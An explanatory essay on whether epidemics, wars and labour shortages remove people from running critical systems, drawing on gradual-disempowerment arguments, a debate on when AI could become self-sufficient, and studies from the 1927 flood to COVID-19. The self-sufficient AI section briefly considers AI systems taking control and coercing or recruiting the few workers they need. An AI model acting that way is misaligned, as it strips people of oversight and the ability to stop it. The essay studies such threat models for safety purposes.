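# How crises remove people from the operation of critical systems

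## Human workers as a check, and how a crisis could remove them

Critical systems are services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, transport and food, and the factories and supply lines behind them. People run most of these systems, with varying help from machines. An epidemic, a war or a labour shortage can keep those people from their posts or make them much more expensive to employ, and organisations have sometimes responded by replacing them with machines or moving them to a distant control room. This interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because workers a system depends on are also in a position to watch it, refuse to serve it and stop it. If emergencies regularly take workers out of that position and they do not return to it, a society could lose a check on its own machinery without anyone deciding to give it up.

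Human dependency means that a system cannot keep running without people's work or consent. The operational loop is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that keeps a service running. Oversight is people's ability to notice what a system does and to correct or stop it. Dependency and oversight often occur together, and they are easy to confuse until a job starts to be handed over.

### Four degrees of human involvement

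A lifting bridge over a town canal can be operated in four ways. Under on-site operation, a keeper in a cabin beside the bridge sees a boat coming, checks that the road is clear, lowers the barriers, raises the deck and brings it down again. This sequence is one turn of the operational loop. Under remote operation, the keeper does the same things from an office across town, using cameras and a data link. Under supervisory operation, software detects boats and operates a dozen bridges while one person watches the screens and steps in when something looks wrong. Under unattended operation, nobody is in the loop, and no one deals with a fault until a skipper or a stuck driver telephones someone.

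Human dependency falls along this scale, though unevenly. If each remote keeper still works one bridge, the town needs as many keepers as before, but they no longer have to be at the bridge, and a cut cable can now stop the traffic. The large drop in numbers comes with supervision, when one person oversees a dozen bridges. Even the unattended bridge needs somebody to grease the hinges and replace the sensors. So when the cabin closes, much of the town's dependency moves to other people, usually fewer of them and with different skills.

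A bridge keeper whom the town needs can do three separate things for it. The keeper can notice and report problems, such as a cyclist who has ducked under the barrier or a hinge that has started to grind. The keeper can also refuse an order or stop the bridge, for instance when a manager wants the deck raised while an ambulance is approaching. And when the power fails, the keeper can restore service by turning a crank. A remote keeper can still refuse, but will not hear the hinge and cannot reach the crank. A supervisor with a dozen screens can still stop a bridge, but may notice trouble late. Engineers call the ability to restore service by hand a manual fallback only if staff have kept in practice, so a crank that nobody has turned for five years does not count.

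None of this gives the keeper authority. The town council sets the opening hours and can dismiss the keeper. But the council's orders don't move the bridge until someone or something carries them out, and as long as a person does this, the council has to issue orders that a person will accept. Conversely, a law can give a person authority over a machine, or even require them to oversee it, without making the machine depend on them. For example, a councillor might have the legal right to halt an automatic bridge but not know that it is malfunctioning or whom to call.

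*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo, 2026) describes a whole society in which people keep their votes and formal powers while automated processes, which run the same with or without them, gradually take over the real decisions. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow, so they delegate more of it. People who no longer do the work then lose the ability to do it, and without that ability they cannot contest the results. This argument is theoretical and concerns a world with far more capable AI than today's. The loss of ability through disuse is the part that researchers can already test in ordinary workplaces.

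### The argument from human dependency

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that being needed protects people. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that two kinds of influence keep institutions serving human interests. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote, boycott, strike or choose what to buy. Implicit influence arises without anyone intending it, because institutions run on human labour and thought and so have to keep people alive, trained and tolerably willing. In the United States, pay for labour has taken about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, so the economy consists mostly of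 people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may well be more important than explicit influence, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

States are the clearest example of this mechanism. A government needs taxes, officials and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend the vote, an argument that Kulveit and colleagues take from the social scientist Charles Tilly. Dictatorships also need people, if only to staff the police, and police officers can refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, so their governments can ignore them more easily. Comparing countries that depend on their citizens to different degrees is the closest the argument comes to a test. The test is rough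 because oil states differ from their neighbours in many other ways and still employ human soldiers.

The paper argues that if AI takes over labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken together. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can use machines instead. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Economies, states and cultures also affect one another. If a government supports displaced workers by taxing AI profits, it solves one problem but also gains power over the workers, who lose the influence they had over it. If all three systems change in this way together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes at all, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe.

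Dependence on people gives them only limited protection. Slave plantations depended entirely on the enslaved, and Kulveit and colleagues grant that states have robbed and murdered people they needed. They claim only that a system run by people will sooner or later collapse if it fails to meet basic human needs. Relying on human workers also has drawbacks. Officials whom nobody can replace may take bribes or build private power bases, and the paper lists freedom from both among the attractions of automated government. Workers don't have to be virtuous to be a useful check, but the abuses they prevent must outweigh the ones they commit. That seems likely for soldiers and police, but less obvious for bridge keepers.

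*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technical progress and say too little about the societies in which technology develops, which can delay it. The objection is fairly strong at the scale of a single bridge or power station, where unions, regulators, insurers and budget committees all have a say in whether a machine is installed. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose to competitors that do not, and that states face the same pressure from rival states. But competition usually works slowly enough for the people who can delay a machine to organise against it, whereas an emergency might bypass them in a few weeks.

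### Self-sufficient AI

At the far end of the scale is a system that does not depend on humans at all. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines this condition in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to repair the power supply and the buildings just to keep running, and to grow they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations.

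Cotra considers deployment as well as ability when judging whether an AI population is self-sufficient. If AIs could run the power stations but people still did the work, the AIs might be in trouble when the people died, and the population would not clearly qualify. She doubts that this gap between ability and deployment would last long, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own operations. She guesses that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she forecast that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

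The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at under 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee bases his argument on the slow spread of delivery robots. He had visited a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and he wrote at the time that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. They had needed no major invention, but repairs, labour and thin margins had slowed their spread.

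Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited more by their hardware or their software. Cotra suspects the software, which improves with the rest of AI. Lee points to problems with hands, energy use, and an elbow motor that wears out after a week. They also disagree about tacit knowledge, meaning what workers know that isn't in the manuals. Lee supposes that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI would work out the rest by trial and error. If she is right, experienced staff are a much weaker safeguard than they seem.

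The weaker milestones in the debate are more useful than the headline one for assessing human workers as a check. They concern how many people a given population of AIs needs, and whether those people need expertise or an AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks that directing unskilled workers this way could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes that nobody would put up with it. These workers would be indispensable and could still refuse to work, but they would make no decisions. They would struggle to notice that anything was wrong, since only the AI would understand the process, and they could not restore the service by hand without it.

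Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough if they filled the gaps in the work of millions of robots. Lee said no, because machines may do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the last 1%, and the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep the current AI population going, and Lee did not dispute it. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of production and track this number as it shrinks. The number matters for safety because a plan to coerce or recruit the necessary people is feasible with a few hundred but not with ten million. She also thinks AI systems might take control and hold it while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

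Some of today's dependence on human workers is in construction. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses figures of about 5 person-years of labour for each megawatt of new data-centre capacity and 6 for each megawatt of new generation. At those rates, a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply would take about 11,000 person-years to build.

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a test that can serve as a measure of human dependency, which is how much a sector's output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major sector, the fall would always have been 100%. Combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can do, but without people they would stand idle and everyone would starve. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when machines alone can first produce some output, however little; parity when removing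 the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people; and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, since each makes the other more productive. A railway could lose 90% of its capacity without its computers and all of it without its staff.

Both debaters named humanoid robots as something to watch, and Lee said that a rapid takeoff in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, most of them for research or marketing because they could do little useful work. Eastmoney (2026) reported in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Pass 16,000 in Third Quarter* that the market analysts Counterpoint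 Research counted over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. But Yang Liang (2026), citing the same analysts in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Up Nearly 300% in First Half of 2026*, reported that entertainment, research, education and data collection took over 60% of the robots shipped in that half-year, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received roughly 4,000 robots in that period.

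### How an emergency could tip the decision

Cotra expects profit to be the main reason people are removed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be competition. The crisis claim adds a separate cause, which can operate with ordinary machinery. Its steps can be checked against actual cases: an emergency makes human work more expensive or impossible, organisations respond by automating, and the change outlasts the emergency.

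Each step can fail. An employer may find that masks and a second shift keep people at work for very little money. An organisation that does lose staff may raise wages, cut the service, or obtain an emergency waiver that temporarily lets the remaining staff work longer hours. It may also have people operate the system remotely, which changes what they can notice and repair but leaves the service dependent on them. Machines brought in for an emergency may be removed when it ends. Denain and Rivière studied how fast factories expanded output under sudden demand. In the most comparable cases, mostly from wartime, growth rates rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. Output dropped sharply when the wartime demand ended. Their subject is production rather than the replacement of workers, but it shows that a crisis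 can greatly speed up a change that does not last.

Whether automation lasts depends largely on costs, and a small model makes the conditions explicit. Suppose that people do a job for *h* a year, that machines would do it for *m*, and that changing over costs *K* once. The firm discounts the future at a rate *r*, so that money due in a year counts for 1/(1 + *r*) of money today, and a saving that recurs every year for ever is worth the yearly saving divided by *r*. An emergency adds *e* to the yearly cost of people for two years and leaves the machines unaffected. Counting costs at the end of each year, the firm gains by switching, even if it never switches back, when

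(*h* − *m*)/*r* + *e*/(1 + *r*) + *e*/(1 + *r*)² > *K*

Suppose a firm's workers cost 10 a year, machines to replace them would cost 9 a year, and switching would cost 15 once. In normal times, switching saves 1 a year, which is worth 10 today at a discount rate of 10%. That is less than the 15 it costs to switch, so the firm keeps its workers. Then an emergency adds 4 a year for two years to the cost of employing them, through sick pay, protective equipment or lost output. Avoiding that extra cost is worth 3.6 + 3.3, or about 6.9, today. The total saving rises to about 16.9, so the firm switches to machines because the saving now exceeds the cost of switching.

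Small changes in these assumptions would reverse that result. The firm would keep its workers if the emergency added less than about 2.9 a year. It would also keep them if it expected the emergency to last only one year, because the total would then be only 13.6. The same is true if the machines arrive, and the firm pays for them, a year into a two-year emergency, since the switch is again worth only 13.6 on the day they arrive. Such delays are realistic. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, and the wartime American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing.

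The discount rate matters as much as the size of the shock. If the rate rises from 10% to 15% and every cost in the example stays the same, the permanent saving is worth 6.7 and the emergency adds 6.5. The total is about 13.2, and the firm does not switch. The tipping point is near 12%. Firms often cut investment in a crisis, when credit is expensive and managers hoard cash, so the same emergency that makes people expensive can also make machines unaffordable. The argument that crises lead firms to automate does not show that the incentive to automate will always outweigh this effect.

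In both calculations the machines were cheaper to run than the people. Suppose instead that machines cost 11 a year and people cost 10, that the changeover costs only 2, and that an emergency adds 10 a year to the cost of people for two years. The discount rate is again 10%. No firm would choose these machines in normal times. In the emergency, though, switching avoids extra costs with a present value of about 17.4, while paying 1 a year more for the machines forever has a present value of 10. The difference of about 7.4 exceeds the changeover cost of 2, so the firm switches. When the emergency ends, returning to people would save 1 a year, worth 10. The firm would do so if recruiting, training and re-equipping a workforce cost 8, but if that cost 12, it would keep the machines.

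This is persistence, in which a change made for an emergency outlasts it because reversing the change costs more than keeping it. In acceleration, a crisis brings forward a change that was already planned or already paid for itself. If the changeover in the first example had cost 8 instead of 15, the firm would have had good reason to switch before the emergency, which could then have altered only the date. The original example, with its changeover cost of 15, falls between the two. The emergency gave the firm a reason to switch, and afterwards it had no reason to switch back because the machines were cheaper to run. Telling these cases apart in practice requires the organisation's plans from before the emergency and its costs from afterwards, since in all three people leave during a crisis and do not return.

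Rehiring also becomes more expensive over time, as former staff take other jobs, licences lapse, and the people who remember how to run the system by hand retire. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect, anticipatory disinvestment, in which employers stop training people for a task and young people stop learning it once it looks likely to be automated. A firm that could have rehired its operators for 8 in the first year after an emergency may have to pay 12 a few years later, when rehiring them is no longer worth the cost.

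## Labour shocks before 2020

Employers who buy machines after losing workers might have bought them anyway. To find out whether the loss was the reason, researchers would ideally remove workers from some employers at random, but nobody would allow that. The closest substitute is a natural experiment, an event that affects some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the employers' plans. Suppose a county that lost its farm workers went from 10 tractors to 30, while a similar county that kept them went from 10 to 18. If the first county would also have gained 8 tractors had it kept its workers, the loss accounts for the other 12. Nobody can observe directly what would have happened, so much of the work in these studies goes into making that assumption believable.

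### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The cotton plantations along the river relied on the cheap labour of Black sharecroppers and farmhands. Planters kept these workers partly by offering protection from white violence and partly by threatening them with it. After the flood, the Red Cross housed 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas in refugee camps, which local planters in effect controlled. Guards made people work on the levees and beat those who tried to leave. Many families went north anyway, no longer persuaded to stay by the planters' promises of protection.

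In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) compared flooded and dry counties within the same state, using data on 163 cotton-growing counties from 1900 to 1970. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell 14% in flooded counties relative to dry ones. The gap persisted until 1970, though the later estimates are less precise. White people moved in and total population hardly changed, so the planters had lost cheap labour more than they had lost workers overall.

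Farms in the flooded counties mechanised slowly. In 1930, the value of their equipment had only recovered from the flood damage. By 1940 it had grown 46 to 81% more than in counties that did not flood, depending on whether Hornbeck and Naidu adjusted for geography, and by 1970 it was between two and three times as high as if it had kept pace with them. Few of the early purchases were tractors, which were still rare in 1940, and at first farmers also kept more mules and horses. The large increase in farm size came in the 1950s and 1960s, when mechanical cotton pickers became widely available. The loss of labour seems to have made these counties readier to adopt the pickers when they arrived decades later.

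To test whether the river itself explained the difference, Hornbeck and Naidu repeated the comparison along other large southern rivers that had not flooded. Counties near those rivers did not mechanise faster than counties further away. The gap between flooded and unflooded counties also widened for decades, which suggests that farmers were not simply replacing ruined equipment with newer models. If they had been, flooded counties should have moved ahead at once and the others should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. The later figures call for more caution, since other differences between the counties could have affected them over forty years.

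The planters did not want this change. They pressed the Red Cross to send workers back, and land values did not jump as they would have if owners had expected mechanisation to make them richer. Some planters had earlier opposed the Ku Klux Klan to protect their workforce, so their dependence on Black workers gave those workers some protection, but it also gave the planters a reason to stop them leaving. In the previous section's cost model, the flood permanently raised the ordinary cost of labour. The water receded within the year, but the workers did not come back. Their absence is a simpler explanation for why the machines stayed than the cost of reversing the change.

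### The end of the bracero programme

Braceros were Mexican labourers who worked on American farms under agreements between the two governments, usually for six weeks to six months at a time. By the 1950s almost half a million came each year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration made them much more expensive to hire, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise wages and create jobs for American farm workers. Growers therefore had more warning than they would have had in an epidemic or a flood.

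Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used government archives to work out how heavily each state relied on braceros in 1955. They then compared heavily exposed states, such as California and Texas, with states that had employed few or none. In a state where braceros made up 30% of seasonal workers, wages should have risen by about 12% if farms could not adjust, or by about 3% if farms could adjust only by buying more of the equipment they already used. They could rule out both increases. Wages rose no faster in the exposed states, and farms there did not hire more Americans.

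Their explanation depends on farmers using two methods to grow the same crop at the same time. On 100 acres of tomatoes, for example, picking by hand might take four workers an acre and picking by machine one. With 310 workers, farmers can pick 70 acres by hand and 30 by machine. If 90 workers leave, farmers can switch another 30 acres to machines and still have four workers on each hand-picked acre. Those workers are no scarcer relative to the land they work, so their employers don't need to pay them more. The wage stays at the level where both methods are equally profitable until farmers stop using one of them.

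A mechanical tomato harvester that roughly doubled what each worker could pick had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers used it. When the bracero programme ended, growers in California adopted the harvester almost immediately, while growers in Ohio, who had employed hardly any braceros, did not. This comparison is only suggestive, because only those two states have yearly records of machine-harvested tomatoes. Clemens and colleagues also checked whether the harvester might have led to the programme's end by making growers indifferent to losing their workers. Congressional votes suggest it did not, since support for the programme collapsed only among representatives of states that did not rely on it.

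For many crops there was no good machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues tracked production of six of these, including lettuce, asparagus and strawberries, and found large and lasting declines in five. Production of tomatoes and cotton, which did have machines, dipped only briefly. So a shortage of workers led to automation where a machine was already available, and to smaller harvests where none was. An electricity company or a railway has much less freedom to cut its output. Without a suitable machine, it would have to find other people or get more work out of the ones it had.

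### Recruitment in the Napoleonic wars

Wars remove workers on a larger scale. In 1809 the British army and militia had 300,000 men and the navy another 141,000. Together they made up nearly 15% of men of prime working age in England and Wales, according to Bruno Caprettini's *Where have all the workers gone?* in Broadstreet. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, compared places within the country and found that employers adopted more labour-saving machines where the armed forces had recruited more heavily.

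That correlation could reflect reverse causation, because men who had lost their jobs to machines might have been more willing to enlist. To address this, Voth and colleagues used a technique called instrumental variables. They looked only at the part of naval recruitment predicted by how easily warships could reach the nearby coast, which had nothing to do with local employers. Places that lost more men for this reason also adopted more labour-saving machines.

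Other kinds of new technology did not spread faster on coasts with good access for warships, which suggests that the machines did not spread there simply because merchants also had good access and trade brought new inventions. The shortage of labourers encouraged automation most where people with mechanical skills were plentiful, because somebody had to build, install and repair the machines.

This qualifies the crisis claim, because an epidemic can keep technicians at home along with everyone else. The shortage also lasted for years in all three cases, so none of them shows what employers do when they expect their staff back in a month.

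### Recessions and routine jobs

In a recession, more people are looking for jobs, often at lower wages, so any automation must have a cause other than a shortage of workers. Economists have nevertheless found that when American employers cut routine jobs, they do so almost entirely during recessions. Routine jobs consist mostly of following set procedures, and include those of bank tellers, secretaries, machine operators and assemblers.

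In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, later updated with data to 2017), Jaimovich and Siu found that the number of routine jobs relative to the adult population fell by about a quarter after 1990. The period's three recessions, together with the six months before and after each, accounted for 88% of that fall but only about a fifth of the period. Routine employment fell by 11.3% in two years around the recession of 2007 to 2009, and was mostly flat between recessions.

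After the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982, by contrast, routine employment started to recover within seven months. The usual explanation for the change is that computers and other machines became able to do more of the work. The decline of manufacturing explains only part of it, since other sectors accounted for 63% of the routine jobs lost after 1990. Jaimovich and Siu also calculated that if routine jobs had recovered after the later recessions as they had after the earlier ones, total employment would have started growing again within five to seven months. It actually kept falling for 17 to 23 months.

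Job counts alone cannot show that employers were installing technology. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn looked for more direct evidence in a database of nearly all online job advertisements from around the 2007–09 recession. Firms asked for more skills where local employment grew more slowly, mostly within the same occupations they had hired for before. These requirements stayed high after local economies recovered, which suggests that firms were not simply taking advantage of a temporary surplus of overqualified applicants. Among publicly traded firms, those that raised their requirements most also added the most capital. The increase in skill requirements was concentrated in routine occupations.

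In *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?*, Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018) model firms that must halt production for a while to install a new technology. A recession makes halting cheaper because firms have fewer orders to lose, whereas a labour shortage makes workers more expensive. Either can lead a firm to make the change. Scarce credit discourages investment, but in 2007–09 American firms cut spending on software and industrial equipment much less than spending on buildings, and software and equipment spending recovered quickly.

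When Kopytov and colleagues ran their model without that recession, the routine share of employment still fell to its actual level by 2012. On this estimate, the recession brought the decline forward by only a few years, though the exact date depends on the model's assumptions about how fast the technology was improving. The 88% figure should therefore not be read as the share of jobs that recessions destroyed, because most of the losses could have happened in recessions even if recessions had little effect on how many jobs were eventually lost.

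### Why other countries look different

If technology makes routine job losses in American recessions permanent, it should do the same in other rich countries, where routine jobs have also declined. Graetz and Michaels (2016) tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, using data on 71 recessions, 28 industries and 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They asked whether employment recovered more slowly from recessions after 1985 than from earlier ones, and whether the difference was greater in industries that used more routine labour.

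In the United States, growth in hours worked during the first year of recovery worsened after 1985 by an extra 2 percentage points in industries one standard deviation more routine-intensive than average. Across all 17 countries studied, the corresponding figure was about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Routine-intensive industries already suffered deeper recessions before 1985, and this did not get noticeably worse afterwards. Graetz and Michaels concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. One of their alternative measures leaves some doubt, because industries that relied heavily on computing and communications equipment recovered jobs somewhat more slowly in the first year.

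Part of the conflict may arise because the researchers counted different things. If an insurer dismisses fifty filing clerks and hires fifty analysts, Jaimovich and Siu's occupational data show the loss of fifty routine jobs, while data on the insurance industry show no change. Industry data could therefore miss a good deal of automation, but they are still of some use, because Graetz and Michaels found the American pattern in them. Their separate test on workers with middling levels of education found no special harm to those workers in routine-intensive industries even in the United States, so its failure to find any abroad proves little.

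The two pairs also disagree about whether recoveries abroad became jobless at all. Jaimovich and Siu examined 14 western European countries and measured how much of the employment lost in a recession came back within a year. Before 1990, the average gain was 1.44 times the loss. After 1990, employment fell by a further 0.73 times the loss, although output recovered about as strongly as before. Graetz and Michaels used annual rather than quarterly data, counted hours rather than jobs, and did not scale the recovery by the size of the loss. Counting hours could matter a lot, because total hours can rise while the number of jobs is still falling if employers shorten everyone's week in a recession and lengthen it afterwards. Jaimovich and Siu's European figures cover all jobs together, so they do not show that routine jobs were responsible.

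Countries may also really differ. Graetz and Michaels suggest that American firms may have adopted technology differently, or that the cause was American policies and institutions, such as longer unemployment benefits, which may have slowed hiring, and weaker unions, which may have made it easier to replace workers in a downturn. Most of the findings would be consistent if technology determined which jobs disappear over decades and labour institutions affected whether employers cut them all at once. Nobody has yet shown this, and testing it would require comparable occupational data across countries. Until then, the American record is weak evidence that a recession will remove workers elsewhere.

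### What counts of jobs and machines leave out

These studies are most informative about when employers replace people with machines. Employers did so when a usable machine already existed and the loss of labour lasted, and more readily where they could find mechanics. The same conditions probably matter in a port or a power station, though employers there face licensing and staffing rules that tomato growers did not.

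None of the researchers measured whether the remaining workers could still notice a fault or stop the machinery. California's harvester roughly doubled output per worker, so a grower still needed about half the usual crew for the same crop. That smaller crew could presumably still stop the harvest by walking out and leaving the fruit to rot. In a control room, by contrast, losing one of two operators might leave nobody free to investigate an alarm.

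The occupational categories are also too broad to isolate critical work. Jaimovich and Siu's routine group includes lorry drivers, dressmakers and travel agents. Hershbein and Kahn get closer to what a job involves, because they can see employers asking for different skills under the same job title. But an advertisement that lists computer skills does not show whether the new employee will be allowed to override the computer.

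Some changes in oversight would not appear in such data. If the bridge keepers in the previous section moved to a remote office, with one keeper still assigned to each bridge, the only trace would be spending on cameras and cables. To see what the keepers had lost, a researcher would need to know where they worked, how many bridges each keeper watched, and when they had last raised a bridge by hand.

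## What firms did during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 kept people away from their workplaces in most of the world at once, and many observers expected employers to replace them with machines, which cannot catch or spread a virus. Large companies seemed to agree. *Pandemics and Automation* (Saadi Sedik and Yoo, 2021) cites a 2020 World Economic Forum survey in which half of the business leaders and personnel strategists said they would speed up the automation of jobs.

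### What earlier epidemics suggested

Saadi Sedik and Yoo, writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), looked at what factories had done after four earlier outbreaks: SARS in 2003, H1N1 swine flu in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. They took robot sales from 2000 to 2018 from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, and matched them to employment in 18 industries in 40 countries. Then, for each number of years *k* from 0 to 4, they estimated a separate equation:

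*R*ₖ = *β*ₖ*D* + controls + error

Here *R*ₖ is the number of robots an industry installed between the year of the epidemic and *k* years later, per 1,000 people it employed at the start. *D* is 1 if an epidemic reached the country that year and 0 if not. The controls account for lasting differences between countries and between industries, world economic growth, and each industry's recent robot purchases. The coefficient *β*ₖ is the number of extra robots per 1,000 workers associated with an epidemic after *k* years.

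An epidemic was associated with about 0.35 extra robots per 1,000 employees after two years and about 0.7 after four. The four-year increase is slightly less than one year's purchases for the average industry in the sample, which installed 0.8 robots per 1,000 employees a year. In another version of the calculation, the increase was about 20%. The estimates are imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.25 for the four-year figure. The increase was statistically significant only for epidemics with many cases or deaths, or with a serious economic downturn.

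Saadi Sedik and Yoo proposed two mechanisms. After a large shock, firms restructure and move towards methods that need less labour, as economists had already argued about recessions. Firms also adopt robots so that they can keep working through the next epidemic if staff fall ill. In a summary for the IMF, they warned that low-skilled workers might face a jobless recovery.

The evidence for this is weaker than the number of countries suggests. If each country an epidemic reached counts as one event, swine flu accounts for 37 of the 57 events. It arrived in 2009, during the financial crisis, and missed only three countries in the sample, which left almost no unaffected countries for comparison. Controlling for each year would have absorbed the effect of swine flu entirely. Saadi Sedik and Yoo controlled for five-year periods instead, so *β*ₖ may partly measure factories' recovery from the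 financial crisis.

They knew about this problem and ran several checks. When they dropped swine flu, the estimates stayed about the same size but became less precise. They also added an indicator for recessions, and replaced the yes-or-no variable with counts of cases and deaths, with broadly similar results. Without swine flu, though, the remaining events include Ebola in Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States, and SARS in six European countries. Doctors found only a handful of cases in each country, far too few to keep a factory's staff at home. An increase in robot purchases after such an event is more likely to be a coincidence than a response to lost labour.

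### Investment by German firms

For *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis*, Arntz, Böhm and colleagues (2025) surveyed managers by telephone at 3,003 German workplaces between October 2021 and July 2022. The workplaces were a representative sample of private and public employers. Managers reported what new technology they had invested in since 2016, when they had invested, and whether the COVID-19 pandemic was the reason.

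The survey sorted equipment into three levels. A hand-controlled drilling machine is manual technology. A personal computer or an ordinary industrial robot is digital technology. Frontier technology, the top level, dates from the late 2000s or later. It controls itself and connects fully to the firm's central IT system, so work continues largely without human intervention. In a factory this might be a robot with advanced sensors or a system that coordinates all the machines in real time, which comes close to supervisory or unattended operation. In an office it might be cloud computing or automated marketing.

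The share of firms making their main investment in frontier office technology fell from just over 6% a year before the pandemic to 3.6% during it. Among manufacturers, the share making their main investment in frontier production technology fell from 3% a year to 0.5%. Managers gave the pandemic as the reason for about half of the main investments in office technology made after it began, and for practically none of those in production technology.

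Arntz and colleagues also asked firms about secondary investments, because a question about only the most important one could miss smaller, hurried purchases. Including these, 10.1% of firms had invested in frontier office technology because of the pandemic. Such an investment was associated with a smaller rise in the share of a firm's office equipment that was at the frontier than one made before the pandemic (5 percentage points compared with 12.5). Even the 5 points may be an overestimate, because these firms already had more ambitious plans in 2016.

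Arntz and colleagues estimated the pandemic's effect by assuming that investment would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace. In the three and a half years before the pandemic, investment had added 3.2 percentage points to the average firm's frontier share, or about 0.9 points a year. At that pace, it would have added 1.9 points over the next 2.1 years. It actually added about 0.6, a shortfall of 1.3 points, or 1.4 years of normal investment. The plans that some of the same firms reported in 2016 imply a slightly larger shortfall.

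This estimate assumes that investment would have continued as before without the pandemic, but German firms might have slowed their investment for other reasons. Arntz and colleagues found that regional infection rates and falls in demand did not reliably predict how a firm's investment changed, and they attribute the decline to general uncertainty and weak demand across the economy. That makes it hard to say how much of the decline was due to the virus. The finding also counts against the belief that the pandemic sped up automation, since the firms it disrupted most should have automated most. Firms that invested during the pandemic did not plan to invest more than others over the following five years, so there was no sign of a delayed surge.

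Firms did change the kind of technology they bought. Equipment for remote work and communication made up little more than 10% of frontier office investments before the pandemic, but more than half of those that managers attributed to the pandemic. Firms that made such investments increased the share of their employees working from home by 21 percentage points more than similar firms did. They also put fewer people on short-time work, a scheme under which the state pays part of the wages of employees whose hours have been cut. The equipment let employees such as accountants do the same jobs from home, so these firms depended on the same people as before.

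### Surveys with a more positive reading

Surveys of firms by two other groups of economists suggested much greater change over the same period. For *The Pandemic Push*, Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,941 private German workplaces in February 2021. About two in three had invested in digital technology in the first year of the pandemic, and about half had done so because of it. That is five times the share that Arntz and colleagues found in the same country over a longer period.

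Most of the gap comes from what counted as an investment. Gathmann and colleagues asked about eight categories. The most common purchase was hardware such as laptops and cameras (59% of workplaces), followed by communication software such as Microsoft Teams (40%) and remote access (36%). A small firm that bought two laptops and a video-call subscription would have counted as investing. The questions did not cover robots or other production technology, so the survey cannot show whether factories automated.

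The other difference is that Gathmann and colleagues asked whether the pandemic was the reason for a purchase, but had no comparable investment rate from before it. Suppose that 12 firms in 100 would normally buy a new system in a two-year period, and that during a pandemic only 8 do, 4 of them because of the pandemic. Asking firms for their reasons would reveal the 4 purchases that the pandemic caused, but not that there were 4 fewer purchases than normal. Gathmann and colleagues did ask managers for an overall judgement, and 29% thought that the pandemic had accelerated or expanded digital investment, while only 2% thought it had slowed it. The 29% may well be right about laptops and software.

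Their evidence on jobs also conflicts with the IMF's warning. Firms that invested kept more of their regular staff on normal hours and laid off fewer marginal workers, the low-paid part-timers who do not qualify for short-time work. In the version published in 2024, Gathmann and colleagues found that young workers and those with low or medium skills benefited most. They compared investing firms with others before and during the pandemic and found no difference in the earlier trends. Still, better-run firms may have been more able both to invest and to keep staff.

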